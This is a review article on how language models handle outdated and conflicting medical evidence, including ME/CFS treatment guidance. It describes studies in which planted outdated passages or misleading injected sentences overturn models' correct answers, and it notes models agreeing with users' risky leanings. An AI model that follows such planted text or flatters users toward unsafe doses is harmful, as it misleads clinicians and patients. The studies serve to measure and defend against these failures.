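*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's systematic reviews had changed their conclusions. Eight models, answering from memory without documents, gave the superseded conclusion between 32% and 41% of the time. These rates are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they seem, because random guessing among the three possible answers (supported, refuted or not enough information) would give the old one a third of the time. The training data of one model, OLMo 2, are more informative because they are public. Older reviews appear in them more often than newer ones, having had longer to spread across the web, so training on such text exposes a model to the old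 conclusion more often than the new one.

An old document can do more damage, because it can overturn an answer the model already has right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with 87 real reversals in medicine. One reversed the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pumped normally. The researchers first asked each question without documents, then added one item of outdated evidence to those the model had answered correctly. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 questions correctly, and the outdated item overturned 74 of those answers (89%).

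That figure is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for clinical tools. The evidence was a single line with a year and the old advice, under a heading that called it the "most current" documentation. The prompt probably also included an instruction to follow the documentation where it conflicted with prior knowledge, as the study's main prompt did. When two smaller models were tested with a neutral heading and no such instruction, outdated evidence overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Many retrieval systems include an instruction to rely on the documents, which is sensible only if the documents are current.

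When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current advice instead, all six open models in that test answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly, so the models followed whichever version they received. Their test had put the wrong advice in the passage, whereas DriftMedQA put it in the patient's story and the right advice in the passage. In both experiments, models often accepted wrong advice because it was in the prompt.

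### Dates and expiry dates

Putting a date on each passage had little effect. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old evidence twice, once with a question date when the evidence was still valid and once with a later date. They subtracted the share of old answers at the later date from the share at the earlier one. A result of 1 means the model always switched at the right time, and 0 means the date made no difference.

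| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched recommendations almost perfectly once the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying. Labelling a passage "replaced in 2024" is therefore much more useful than labelling it "published in 2018". But to add the replacement date, someone must link each recommendation to its successor, since a guideline published in 2018 may still be in force.

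Ranking newer documents higher helped somewhat. For each question, the researchers gave the search one current document and two outdated ones. They ranked these by giving equal weight to similarity and date, with a small bonus for wording about replacement. In medicine, retrieval then overturned 53% of GPT-4o's correct answers, down from 62%. When the dates were wrong, the system never selected the current document.

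### Newer models and real revisions

The seven models tested in DriftMedQA, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between real versions of guidelines. They point out that Wu and colleagues had used made-up outdated advice. On their questions, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%.

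In a separate run with search tools, GPT-5's accuracy on current advice rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with ToolUniverse but fell to 76.6% with Biomni. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts among the retrieved documents, and describe a case in which the model found the right guideline, also retrieved other web pages, and answered wrongly. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one case how often it happens.

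*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the most recent test, ChronoEvo, built from 1,709 real changes to recommendations, 152 of them to a dose or schedule. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, both with their years, and had to write the updated recommendation. This task is much easier than DriftMedQA in one respect, because the prompt identifies the old advice and asks for an update.

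| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included every important detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always identified what had changed, but about one in twelve of its answers was clinically wrong and more than one in five left out or distorted something important. Repeating old advice was less common. Qwen3-4B, the only model Zeng and colleagues analysed in such detail, wrongly kept superseded content in 5.9% of its answers, most often when a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or extended it to more patients (10.6%). The overall rate would probably be higher without the 541 changes that added new recommendations, because those involved little old advice that the model could keep.

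Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers with superseded content to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice from 4.5% to 2.7%. But the share that included every important detail hardly changed (59.3%), so most incomplete answers had some other cause.

GPT-5 extracted the changes from the guidelines and also graded the answers, so any misreading of a guideline could have affected both the benchmark and the grades. Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers and were somewhat stricter than GPT-5, judging 52.0% complete compared with its 57.3%. Of the 144 answers they judged incomplete, 61 were also clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but still agreed with the new guideline.

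## Two documents that disagree: order effects and the vitamin D dialogues

A new edition of a guideline normally takes precedence over the old one. Two web pages that disagree about a treatment rarely come with such a rule, so the model has to work out which to follow. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu tested this in *When Evidence Conflicts* (May 2026), using pages that people had labelled. The Australian benchmark had used automatic scores to estimate which abstracts conflicted.

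The pages come from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026), a set of 920 yes/no health questions. Each question has a known answer, one web page that supports that answer and one that contradicts it. The material comes from TREC competitions on health misinformation, where assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the pages. In one pair about vaping, the correct page warns of "popcorn lung", a serious lung condition, while the incorrect page says vaping is harmless.

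These are ordinary web pages for consumers, so they resemble guidelines and drug references less than the documents in most clinical systems do. The yes/no format also rules out questions about how much of a drug to give. *HealthContradict* mentions an earlier benchmark that comes closer to testing this, ClashEval, which uses UpToDate pages with doses changed by GPT-4o.

### Accuracy with one page and with both

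Six open models, each with 4 to 14 billion parameters, answered every question under five conditions. The instructions were to answer YES or NO from the pages provided, or from memory if there were none.

| Pages in the prompt | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.763 to 0.872 |
| Correct page only | 0.916 | 0.828 to 0.952 |
| Incorrect page only | 0.425 | 0.342 to 0.562 |
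| Both, correct page first | 0.825 | 0.705 to 0.911 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 0.714 | 0.615 to 0.815 |

A correct page raised accuracy by about 9 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 40. The instruction to answer from the page probably accounts for part of that drop, as it did in the tests with outdated medical advice. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have got every question wrong when given only the incorrect page.

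With both pages, the models did no better than they had from memory, even in the more favourable order. In the other order, all six did worse than from memory. A system that ordered the two pages at random would average about 0.77 on these questions, which is worse than retrieving nothing. However, the models already answered most of the questions correctly from memory, so retrieval could improve little.

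### The same pages in the opposite order

Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers, with an average of 18.6%. Since only two answers were possible, each change shows which page the model followed. If it was right only when the correct page came first, it followed the first page both times, and if it was right only when the correct page came second, it followed the second page both times. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and flip rates.

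| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that flipped | Flips that favoured the first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 96% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 59% |

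About four in five flips favoured the first page. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's did, but about a third of Llama-3.1-8B's favoured the second. Qwen3.5-9B, the most recent of the six models, showed no clear bias toward either position. Its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders, which could be chance, but one in nine of its answers changed. Accuracy can therefore be similar in both orders even when many answers change.

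A retrieval system usually orders passages by similarity score, so the wording of the question can decide which of two similar passages comes first. If a similar order effect applies to doses, the apixaban dose recommended for the 74-year-old man could change with the doctor's wording, even if the prompt always contained both regulators' passages.

Putting the most trusted document first won't always help, because the direction of the order bias varies. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfali and Östling, 2025) placed three mutually exclusive claims in long documents and found that models favoured recent and repeated ones. A developer would have to measure the bias of each model, and do so again after changing the model or the length of the prompt.

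For one question, the order of the two pages completely determined the answer. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered from memory with the reference answer, yes. It gave yes a probability of 1.000 when the correct page came first and 0.000 when the incorrect page came first. A user who saw only one of these probabilities could not have told from it that the answer depended on the order.

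The two pages in this example contradict each other less plainly than their labels suggest. The "correct" page says that the right workouts raise HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides, another fat in the blood, while the "incorrect" page says that exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol. A good answer could explain which blood fats exercise affects, but the test allowed only YES or NO.

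### Confidence under conflict

To measure confidence, Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to YES and NO as its next word. They rescaled the two to add up to 1 and took the larger as the model's confidence, which therefore can't fall below 0.5. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over the groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

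Suppose a model gives 100 answers. In one group of 60, its average confidence is 0.95 and 57 answers (95%) are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. In the other group of 40, its average confidence is 0.85 but only 22 answers (55%) are right, a gap of 0.30. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12.

| Pages in the prompt | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
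|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct page only | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect page only | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct page first | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 0.168 | 0.654 |

The average error rose from 0.057 with the correct page to 0.456 with the incorrect one. With an accuracy of 0.425, that is consistent with an average confidence of about 0.88, so the models were nearly as confident as before but wrong more than half the time. The last column separately measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. With only an incorrect page, it was slightly below 0.5.

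Conflict reduced confidence, but by less than it reduced accuracy. Adding an incorrect page after the correct one lowered average accuracy by 9 points and average confidence by 5. Adding it before the correct page lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by only 6. When the researchers instead started with an incorrect page and put the correct one before it, four of the six models became more confident. The models' confidence seems to have depended more on which page they followed than on whether the pages agreed.

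A model can have a low calibration error and still answer poorly when documents conflict. Meditron3-8B, a model adapted for medicine, had a calibration error of 0.082 with the correct page and 0.022 with both pages and the incorrect one first, but its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. Its lower confidence happened to match its lower accuracy, but a patient would still have received more wrong answers.

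### Deciding when to abstain

Since confidence alone is a poor guide, Han and colleagues combined it with an estimate of risk:

score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

Here risk is the predicted probability that the answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts, and the main experiments used 0.5. Take two answers with made-up values:

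| | Confidence | Predicted risk | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.14 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 |

A ranks first by confidence, and B ranks first by the combined score. If the system answered only when that score was above 0.25, it would give answer B and abstain on A.

The detector, a simple statistical model, estimates the risk from the language model's confidence and vectors of the question and pages. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They set the cutoff on the training questions so that the system would answer about three quarters, half or a quarter of them.

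| Pages in the prompt | Target share answered | Accuracy, confidence alone | Accuracy, combined score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect only | 75% | 40% | 47% | 7.2 |
| Incorrect only | 50% | 40% | 61% | 20.4 |
| Incorrect only | 25% | 39% | 73% | 33.4 |
| Both, incorrect first | 75% | 76% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Both, incorrect first | 50% | 78% | 88% | 10.4 |
| Both, incorrect first | 25% | 80% | 94% | 14.4 |

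If a system answered a quarter of the questions with both pages in the prompt, 94% of its answers would be correct. With only an incorrect page in the prompt, more than a quarter of the few answers it gave would still be wrong.

The largest gains are less certain than they appear in the table. At the 25% target, the system using confidence alone answered about 39 to 40% of the questions, because many answers had nearly identical, very high confidence and the cutoff couldn't separate them. Phi-4's 50-point gain in the incorrect-only condition, the largest of all, comes from comparing 31 answers chosen by the combined score with 62 chosen by confidence.

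A more serious problem is that the researchers trained a separate detector for each condition. In the incorrect-only condition, the page was wrong in every training prompt, so the detector was never trained to distinguish correct pages from incorrect ones. A working system wouldn't have information about which condition applied. It might detect that two passages disagree, but if it could also identify the first as incorrect, it could use the other.

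They also trained a detector by comparing conditions, and it did poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.460 with only the incorrect page and 0.581 with both pages, against 0.718 and 0.725 for the separate detectors. But this detector learned to predict a large fall in confidence compared with the correct-only prompt, rather than wrong answers. Such falls were probably uncommon, since average confidence dropped by only 5 or 6 points. The result shows that a fall in confidence is a poor warning sign. A hospital would need a detector trained on errors from a mixture of conditions, and how well that would perform remains unknown.

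Another approach, which Han and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is to have the model answer from a rewritten summary of the conflicting pages that states their disagreement. This resembles a conflict registry, except that a program would have to find each conflict when the question arrives.

### Answers that leave out the disagreement

A model limited to YES or NO can't mention that its sources disagree, but models allowed longer answers often don't mention it either. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, which tested both commercial and open models, they almost always gave one answer without any sign of uncertainty.

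In a later presentation, Kurfali (2026) calls this "conflict blindness" and distinguishes it from hallucination. Unlike a hallucinated answer, which has no support in the documents, a conflict-blind answer is supported by some of them but omits others that contradict it. A reviewer who checks a medical tool's citations will therefore catch a hallucination but miss conflict blindness. If a system recommends 5 mg of apixaban for the 74-year-old and cites the American label, the citation is real and supports the dose, but the reader would learn about the European dose only by looking for it.

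The newest medical test found a different habit. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. They had sorted the questions into four groups, and two reviewers had confirmed each choice:

- Compatible: the findings agree or complement one another.
- Apparent conflict: differences in the study conditions, such as the type of cell or patient, explain the disagreement.
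- Substantive conflict: the abstracts oppose one another and nothing in them explains why.
- Insufficient evidence: the abstracts don't answer the question.

The models first had to classify each case. They recognised about half of the substantive conflicts (50.6%) and called another 34.9% merely apparent. A model that made this mistake on a dosing question would explain away a real disagreement. For example, it might tell a doctor that two doses suit different patients when experts dispute the dose for the same patient.

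The models then wrote answers. For each substantive conflict, an answer counted as correct only if it committed to the conclusion that the reviewers had picked as best supported by the abstracts. Even when the prompt identified the conflict as substantive and told the model to choose, agreement with the reviewers ranged from 4.10% for Qwen3.6-35B to 33.85% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, with GPT-6.1 Terra at 19.10%. An automatic analysis of the failed answers found that 69.16% didn't commit to any main conclusion and only 1.49% misread the evidence.

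These models were therefore more likely to present both sides without choosing between them than to omit one. The answer format probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study. Each answer had separate fields for a main conclusion, a justification and limitations, which prompted the models to include opposing evidence. Without such prompting, a model can easily leave out a claim buried in a long document. If the format does explain the difference, developers can reduce conflict blindness with little effort by adding a separate field for disagreement.

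A model is sometimes right to hesitate, though. If a large randomised trial contradicts a preliminary study, a doctor needs to know which deserves more weight, and a bare list of findings is little help. But where the evidence leaves the question open, as with apixaban in severe kidney disease, an answer that gives both doses without choosing between them is accurate. Zhang and colleagues kept only conflicts in which reviewers thought one side was clearly stronger, but acknowledge that other conclusions can have some support. In 41.86% of Gemini's failures, the model chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers hadn't preferred.

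The low scores may also understate what current models can do, because GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning off and Gemini with reasoning at the minimum. Reasoning should help a model weigh studies against one another.

### The vitamin D dialogues

A model can mention a conflict and then give advice that ignores it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, using conversations with four user messages, including a conversation about vitamin D. The user first asks about the vitamin's benefits, then asks whether high doses are safe without medical supervision, mentioning that some people take 10,000 international units a day. The user next says that some sources called high doses safe while others warned of kidney damage and hypercalcaemia (too much calcium in the blood), and asks which are correct. Finally, the user, who is 45 and generally healthy, asks what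 daily dose the model would recommend.

Before each reply, the system retrieved five passages and added them to those from earlier in the conversation. The researchers had put misleading sentences at the start of 30% of the passages. Some of these sentences cited the World Health Organization as confirming complete safety, and others called it "absolutely certain" that high doses carry no risk of toxicity.

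The other five conversations followed the same pattern on herbal supplements, software security, cryptocurrency, factory pollution and automated decisions. The published results combine all six, so there is no separate figure for vitamin D. The main experiment used four models. A program counted the third reply in each conversation as acknowledging the contradiction if it contained certain keywords. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, judged whether the advice in the fourth reply was dangerous. People then labelled a sample of 50 conversations per model.

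| Model | Acknowledged, by keyword | Dangerous advice, by model as judge | Acknowledged, by people | Dangerous advice, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% | 28% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% | 14% | 11% |

Acknowledging the contradiction made almost no measurable difference to the final recommendation. In the automatic results, dangerous advice ranged from 9 points less common to 6 points more common after an acknowledgement, depending on the model, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. In the human labels, the difference was no more than about 2 points for any model. But for the larger Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion parameters), dangerous advice was 15 and 10 points more common after an acknowledgement in the automatic results.

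Yu and colleagues conclude that recognising a conflict and acting on it are separate abilities. That may well be true, but their measurements are too poor to establish it. The word "however" accounted for 41% to 68% of the acknowledgements, depending on the model, and people often write "however" without noticing any conflict between sources. The judge rated 41% of a sample of replies dangerous, while people rated 15% dangerous, often because the judge counted discussing risks as endorsing them. Two measures this noisy would show little connection even if acknowledgement did make advice safer. In the third message, the user also told the model that the sources seemed contradictory, so the model could acknowledge the conflict by repeating the user.

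The human labels should be the better evidence, but some of the figures can't be right as published. Annotators found that Mistral acknowledged the contradiction in 8% of its 50 conversations, which is four, and gave dangerous advice after 6.3% of those acknowledgements, but 6.3% of four isn't a whole number. In another sample of 25 replies, from the 32-billion-parameter model, the article reports that 24% were dangerous, which is six, but it also counts ten dangerous replies among those that acknowledged the contradiction. Averaging between annotators might explain some of this, but the article doesn't describe any averaging.

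The same doubts apply to the finding that larger models are more dangerous. The judged rate of dangerous replies rose from 55% to 67%, 87% and 94% as the Qwen2.5 models grew, but a different judge scored the largest model, and it exaggerated danger even more than the first judge did. People put the four rates at 18%, 15%, 22% and 24%, and with only 25 replies per model, those differences could easily be due to chance.

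The researchers also tested a prompt that told the model to express uncertainty if the evidence was contradictory. With Qwen2.5-7B, acknowledgements rose from 51% to 87% and judged danger fell from 67% to 35%. In a small sample rated by people, danger also fell, from 15% to 8%. With Llama-3-8B, acknowledgements rose from 24% to 92%, but judged danger also rose, from 39% to 47%. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that adds caveats will also make doses safer.

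The documents may not have been the main cause of the dangerous replies. When the researchers kept the conversation but stopped passages from building up between messages, the judge still rated 87% of Qwen2.5-7B's third replies dangerous, compared with 94% when the passages accumulated. The user's questions lean towards the risky choice, and a model that tends to agree with users could endorse it even without much influence from the misleading passages. DriftMedQA found a similar tendency to endorse whatever was proposed in a patient's story.

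Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave dangerous final advice at rates of 0.5% or less, even according to a judge that tends to exaggerate. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose to 38.9% when the prompt told it to identify and reconcile the contradictions first, but the judge may have been reacting to the longer discussion of risks. This seems to have happened with Mistral, whose danger rate under that prompt rose from 18% to 57% according to the judge but not according to people.

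A danger rating also doesn't show which dose of vitamin D the models recommended. A reply that suggested a modest dose but dismissed the risk of toxicity could receive the same rating as one that suggested 10,000 units a day. Recording the recommended dose and comparing it with the dose the same model gives without the misleading sentences would show directly whether the conflict changed the advice.

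## ME/CFS: a system that registers guideline conflicts

In the tests described so far, the language model had to detect disagreements between its documents without help. With a conflict registry, a person records the disagreements in advance and a program passes them to the model. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes such a system for myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), an illness over which medical bodies and patients have long disagreed.

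### What is at stake for patients

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, estimates that over 250,000 people in England and Wales have ME/CFS. There is no diagnostic test and no known cure. The core symptom is post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms that can follow even slight physical or mental effort. According to NICE's *Box 1 Severity of ME/CFS*, it typically starts 12 to 48 hours after the effort and lasts for days or weeks. Sometimes it leads to a relapse, after which the person can do less for a long time. People with severe ME/CFS often can't leave the house, and some with very severe ME/CFS need tube feeding.

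The dispute is about two treatments, graded exercise therapy (GET) and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In GET, a patient finds a manageable level of activity and then increases it in fixed steps. The theory behind it is that lost fitness and avoidance of activity keep patients ill. CBT is a talking therapy that works on thoughts and behaviour, and some versions for ME/CFS rested on a similar theory. If the theory is right, withholding these treatments leaves people ill who could improve, but if it is wrong, each increase in exercise risks triggering the illness's main symptom.

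### Why NICE reversed its advice

NICE's 2007 guideline recommended both treatments. The 2021 guideline, quoted in the ME Association's *Incorporating physical activity and exercise*, tells clinicians not to offer any programme that uses "fixed incremental increases" in activity, such as GET. It allows a personalised exercise programme for patients who want one, but a physiotherapist in a specialist team must oversee it. Patients start below their usual level of activity and may move down as well as up. Clinicians can still offer CBT, but only to help people manage symptoms and distress. The guideline describes it as "not curative" (ME Association, *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*).

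NICE's *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021) gives the committee's reasons. It covered 55 trials of non-drug treatments and rated most of the evidence low or very low quality. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and mostly rated their own symptoms, so their expectations could have affected the results. GET reduced fatigue more than usual care did at 12 weeks, but the difference was no longer clinically important at 134 weeks. There was also no clinically important difference in quality of life or the distance walked in six minutes.

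The committee also considered accounts from patients, some of whom described lasting deterioration after trying to persist with exercise, and pressure from therapists to ignore their symptoms. The trials, however, had found no clinically important difference in adverse events between GET and usual care. An expert witness told NICE that nobody would consider a drug for ME/CFS proven unless its trials had adequate blinding or objective measurements, and that the trials of these therapies had produced no positive result with either.

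The change divided the profession. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, wrote that NICE halted publication of the guideline in August 2021 because of "strong views" about treatment, and that several committee members had reportedly walked out. NICE published it that October, after meeting with the professional bodies that had objected.

Critics argue that NICE gave too little weight to randomised trials and too much to patients' accounts. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* calls the new advice a U-turn. Medical leaders, including some from the Royal College of Physicians, objected that NICE's definition of GET did not match the personalised programmes NHS clinics provided under that name. *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature of Graded Exercise Therapy* defends NICE's definition by citing the instructions therapists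 followed in the largest trial. It also cites a later systematic review that found small to moderate benefits from both treatments, but only weak evidence for them.

### How IQWiG interpreted the same trial

That trial, PACE, assigned 641 patients to GET, CBT, pacing (keeping activity within one's limits) or specialist medical care. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2021 National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Guidelines* reports that GET and CBT reduced fatigue and improved physical functioning more than the other two did in the trial. But PACE recruited patients under older criteria that did not require post-exertional malaise, so some may have had a different illness.

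Germany's health ministry asked the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the evidence on treatments, to review what was known about ME/CFS. IQWiG's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis / Chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)* (2023) used a lower threshold than NICE for deciding whether a trial had studied the right patients. In the PACE trial groups that IQWiG used, about 84% of patients had post-exertional malaise, so the trial met IQWiG's threshold but not NICE's.

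| | NICE (2021) | IQWiG (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who must have post-exertional malaise | 95% for evidence to count as direct | 80% for a trial to count at all |
| PACE | Indirect evidence | Included, with a high risk of bias |
| Patients' reports of harm | Considered alongside the trials | Too unreliable to measure the risk, but a reason to investigate it |
| CBT | Offer only as support in managing the illness | "Hint" of benefit in the short and medium term |
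| GET | Do not offer | Benefits and harms cannot be weighed reliably |

A "hint" is the lowest of IQWiG's levels of certainty. IQWiG's 2022 draft had found a hint of benefit for GET too, but IQWiG withdrew this finding because the trial data could not rule out serious side effects (*ME/CFS*, 2023). The average gains were also small. Many patients could walk a few metres further in six minutes, but still not nearly as far as healthy people can.

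In the patient surveys IQWiG reviewed, an average of 51% of respondents reported getting worse after GET and about a third reported improving. For CBT, the averages were 20% worse and 29% better. IQWiG pointed out that people who choose to answer a survey may differ from other patients, but it also found it incomprehensible that nobody in Germany had systematically investigated the reports of serious harm. The trials can't establish whether the treatments harm the sickest patients, because participants had to visit a clinic and about a quarter of people with ME/CFS are housebound or bedbound.

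Other critics think IQWiG trusted the trials too much. *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare* cites an earlier exercise trial in which patients' ratings of their physical functioning rose by 30% while their measured performance fell by 15%.

The two bodies disagree less about the evidence than about what doctors should do with it. IQWiG notes that NICE's review found benefits from both treatments on several measures. IQWiG also stresses that its findings are not recommendations, which medical societies make in Germany. The societies' 2022 guideline on fatigue largely follows NICE and advises strongly against exercise based on the lost-fitness theory, although some of them dissented. IQWiG considers such an absolute rule questionable, partly because German law requires doctors to tell patients about the alternatives. Until better trials exist, it wants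 each patient to decide after hearing about the possible benefits and harms.

To answer accurately about GET, a system would therefore need to report that NICE tells clinicians not to offer it, while IQWiG considers it unknown whether the benefits outweigh the harms and leaves the choice to the patient.

### How ARCagent stores and ranks a conflict

ARCagent searches 1,706 passages from ten sources. More than half (929) come from a 2015 report by the US Institute of Medicine, 214 from NICE's 2021 guideline and 58 from IQWiG. Another 18 summarise data on gene activity and patients' step counts. Chen argues that a collection like this should include superseded guidelines as well as current ones, but NICE's 2007 guideline is not among the ten sources.

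The registry covers four disputes and records the sources' positions on each: GET, CBT, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. Each dispute has a list of trigger phrases that includes everyday wording, so "can I exercise with ME/CFS" counts as a question about GET. Passages relevant to a dispute also carry a label. For GET and CBT, these passages come from NICE and IQWiG.

The system finds passages by keyword and ranks them with this formula:

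score = keyword match + topic boost + fit with the type of question + conflict term

The topic boost is as high as 5.0 for passages on post-exertional malaise when the question concerns it. The conflict term is +1.0 for labelled passages when the question asks about a dispute and −2.0 when it doesn't. Suppose two passages have the same boosts, and their keyword scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.9 and 0.4. If only the first has a conflict label, the formula changes their order:

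| | Labelled passage | Unlabelled passage |
|---|---|---|
| Question triggers the registry | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Question does not trigger it | 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 | 0.4 |

On that scale, the penalty is twice the largest possible keyword score. Without a trigger, a labelled passage with a perfect keyword score ranks below an unlabelled passage that shares no keywords with the question, unless their boosts differ.

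### "Is graded exercise therapy still recommended?"

Chen puts this question to the system in the mode for clinicians. It goes through five steps:

1. The program classifies the question by 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether it concerns treatment or sleep. These determine the topic boosts and add related search terms.
2. It checks the question against the trigger phrases and finds a match for GET.
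3. It searches the collection and looks up where each retrieved source stands on GET. This depends on which source a passage comes from, not on what the passage says.
4. Because NICE and IQWiG have different positions in the registry, labelled passages get the +1.0 bonus. The program also adds a notice to the prompt that the sources conflict, with an instruction to state both positions and name the source of each.
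5. Grok-4.20, a general language model, writes the answer from at most six passages, with no more than two from any source.

If the retrieved sources all agree, the program reports a consensus to the model at step 4. This could mislead the model when the search has missed one side, which is a real possibility for a source with 58 of the 1,706 passages. The program could avoid this mistake by checking every source in the registry, which already contains the missing position.

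The published answer states that major guidelines no longer recommend GET and cites NICE. Then, after the words "Conflict detected", it says IQWiG found "low-certainty short-term benefit for structured activity in some subgroups". That is closer to IQWiG's draft than to its final report, which kept the hint of benefit only for CBT. IQWiG did find small gains from GET on some measures, but concluded that it couldn't weigh them against the possible harm. A doctor could take the answer to mean that a German authority supports GET for certain patients.

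The answer also simplifies NICE's position. It gives the unproven theory and the risk of post-exertional malaise as the grounds for rejecting GET, but leaves out the weak trial evidence. It also doesn't mention the personalised exercise programmes that NICE allows. An answer that follows the instruction to state both positions can look balanced even if it describes one of them inaccurately.

### The scores on conflict questions

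Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions in eight categories, one of which was conflicts between guidelines. The questions came from patient forums, clinicians' cases and the guidelines, and a language model then reworded them to produce more. Each question had a list of key points that a good answer should contain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, checked three times whether the answer covered each point, and the majority result counted. An answer that covered three of four points scored 75%.

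| System | Conflict questions | All questions | All questions, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 87.6 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Grok-4.20 with ordinary retrieval | 86.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| ARCagent (Grok-4.20 with the full system) | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 89.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 90.4 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

Ordinary retrieval slightly lowered Grok's score on conflict questions, while the full ARCagent system raised it by 4.9 points. But Claude, without any documents, scored within 2.1 points of ARCagent. The overall scores are simple averages of the eight category scores, so each category probably has about 150 questions. ARCagent's lead over Claude is then equivalent to about three questions, and could easily be due to chance because many questions are rewordings of one another.

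The human ratings don't confirm ARCagent's lead over Grok. Three medical graduate students, who didn't know which system wrote each answer, rated 50 question-answer pairs on accuracy, caution, citations, usefulness and scope. They scored Grok on its own half a point above ARCagent, while the small model had scored it 4.2 points below. Chen defends the small model as a judge because its average score across all 11 systems (83.1) almost equals the students' (83.3), but the averages don't show that the two disagreed about the top two systems. Fifty pairs are too few to establish that Grok is better, and the students' ratings aren't broken down by category, so nobody has checked the scores on conflict questions.

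The scoring method also favors ARCagent. An answer earns marks for each key point it covers, and the formula doesn't subtract marks for false statements elsewhere. If the key points for a conflict question include naming both bodies, a system that is always instructed to name both will earn those marks, even if it misreports what one of them says. Running the same judge three times removes some of its random errors but not its consistent ones.

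Chen also removed parts of the collection to see which ones mattered:

| Passages available | Score on conflict questions |
|---|---|
| All 1,706 | 92.5 |
| Without IQWiG's 58 | 90.7 |
| Without the 18 on genes and step counts | 90.5 |
| Only those 18 | 88.5 |

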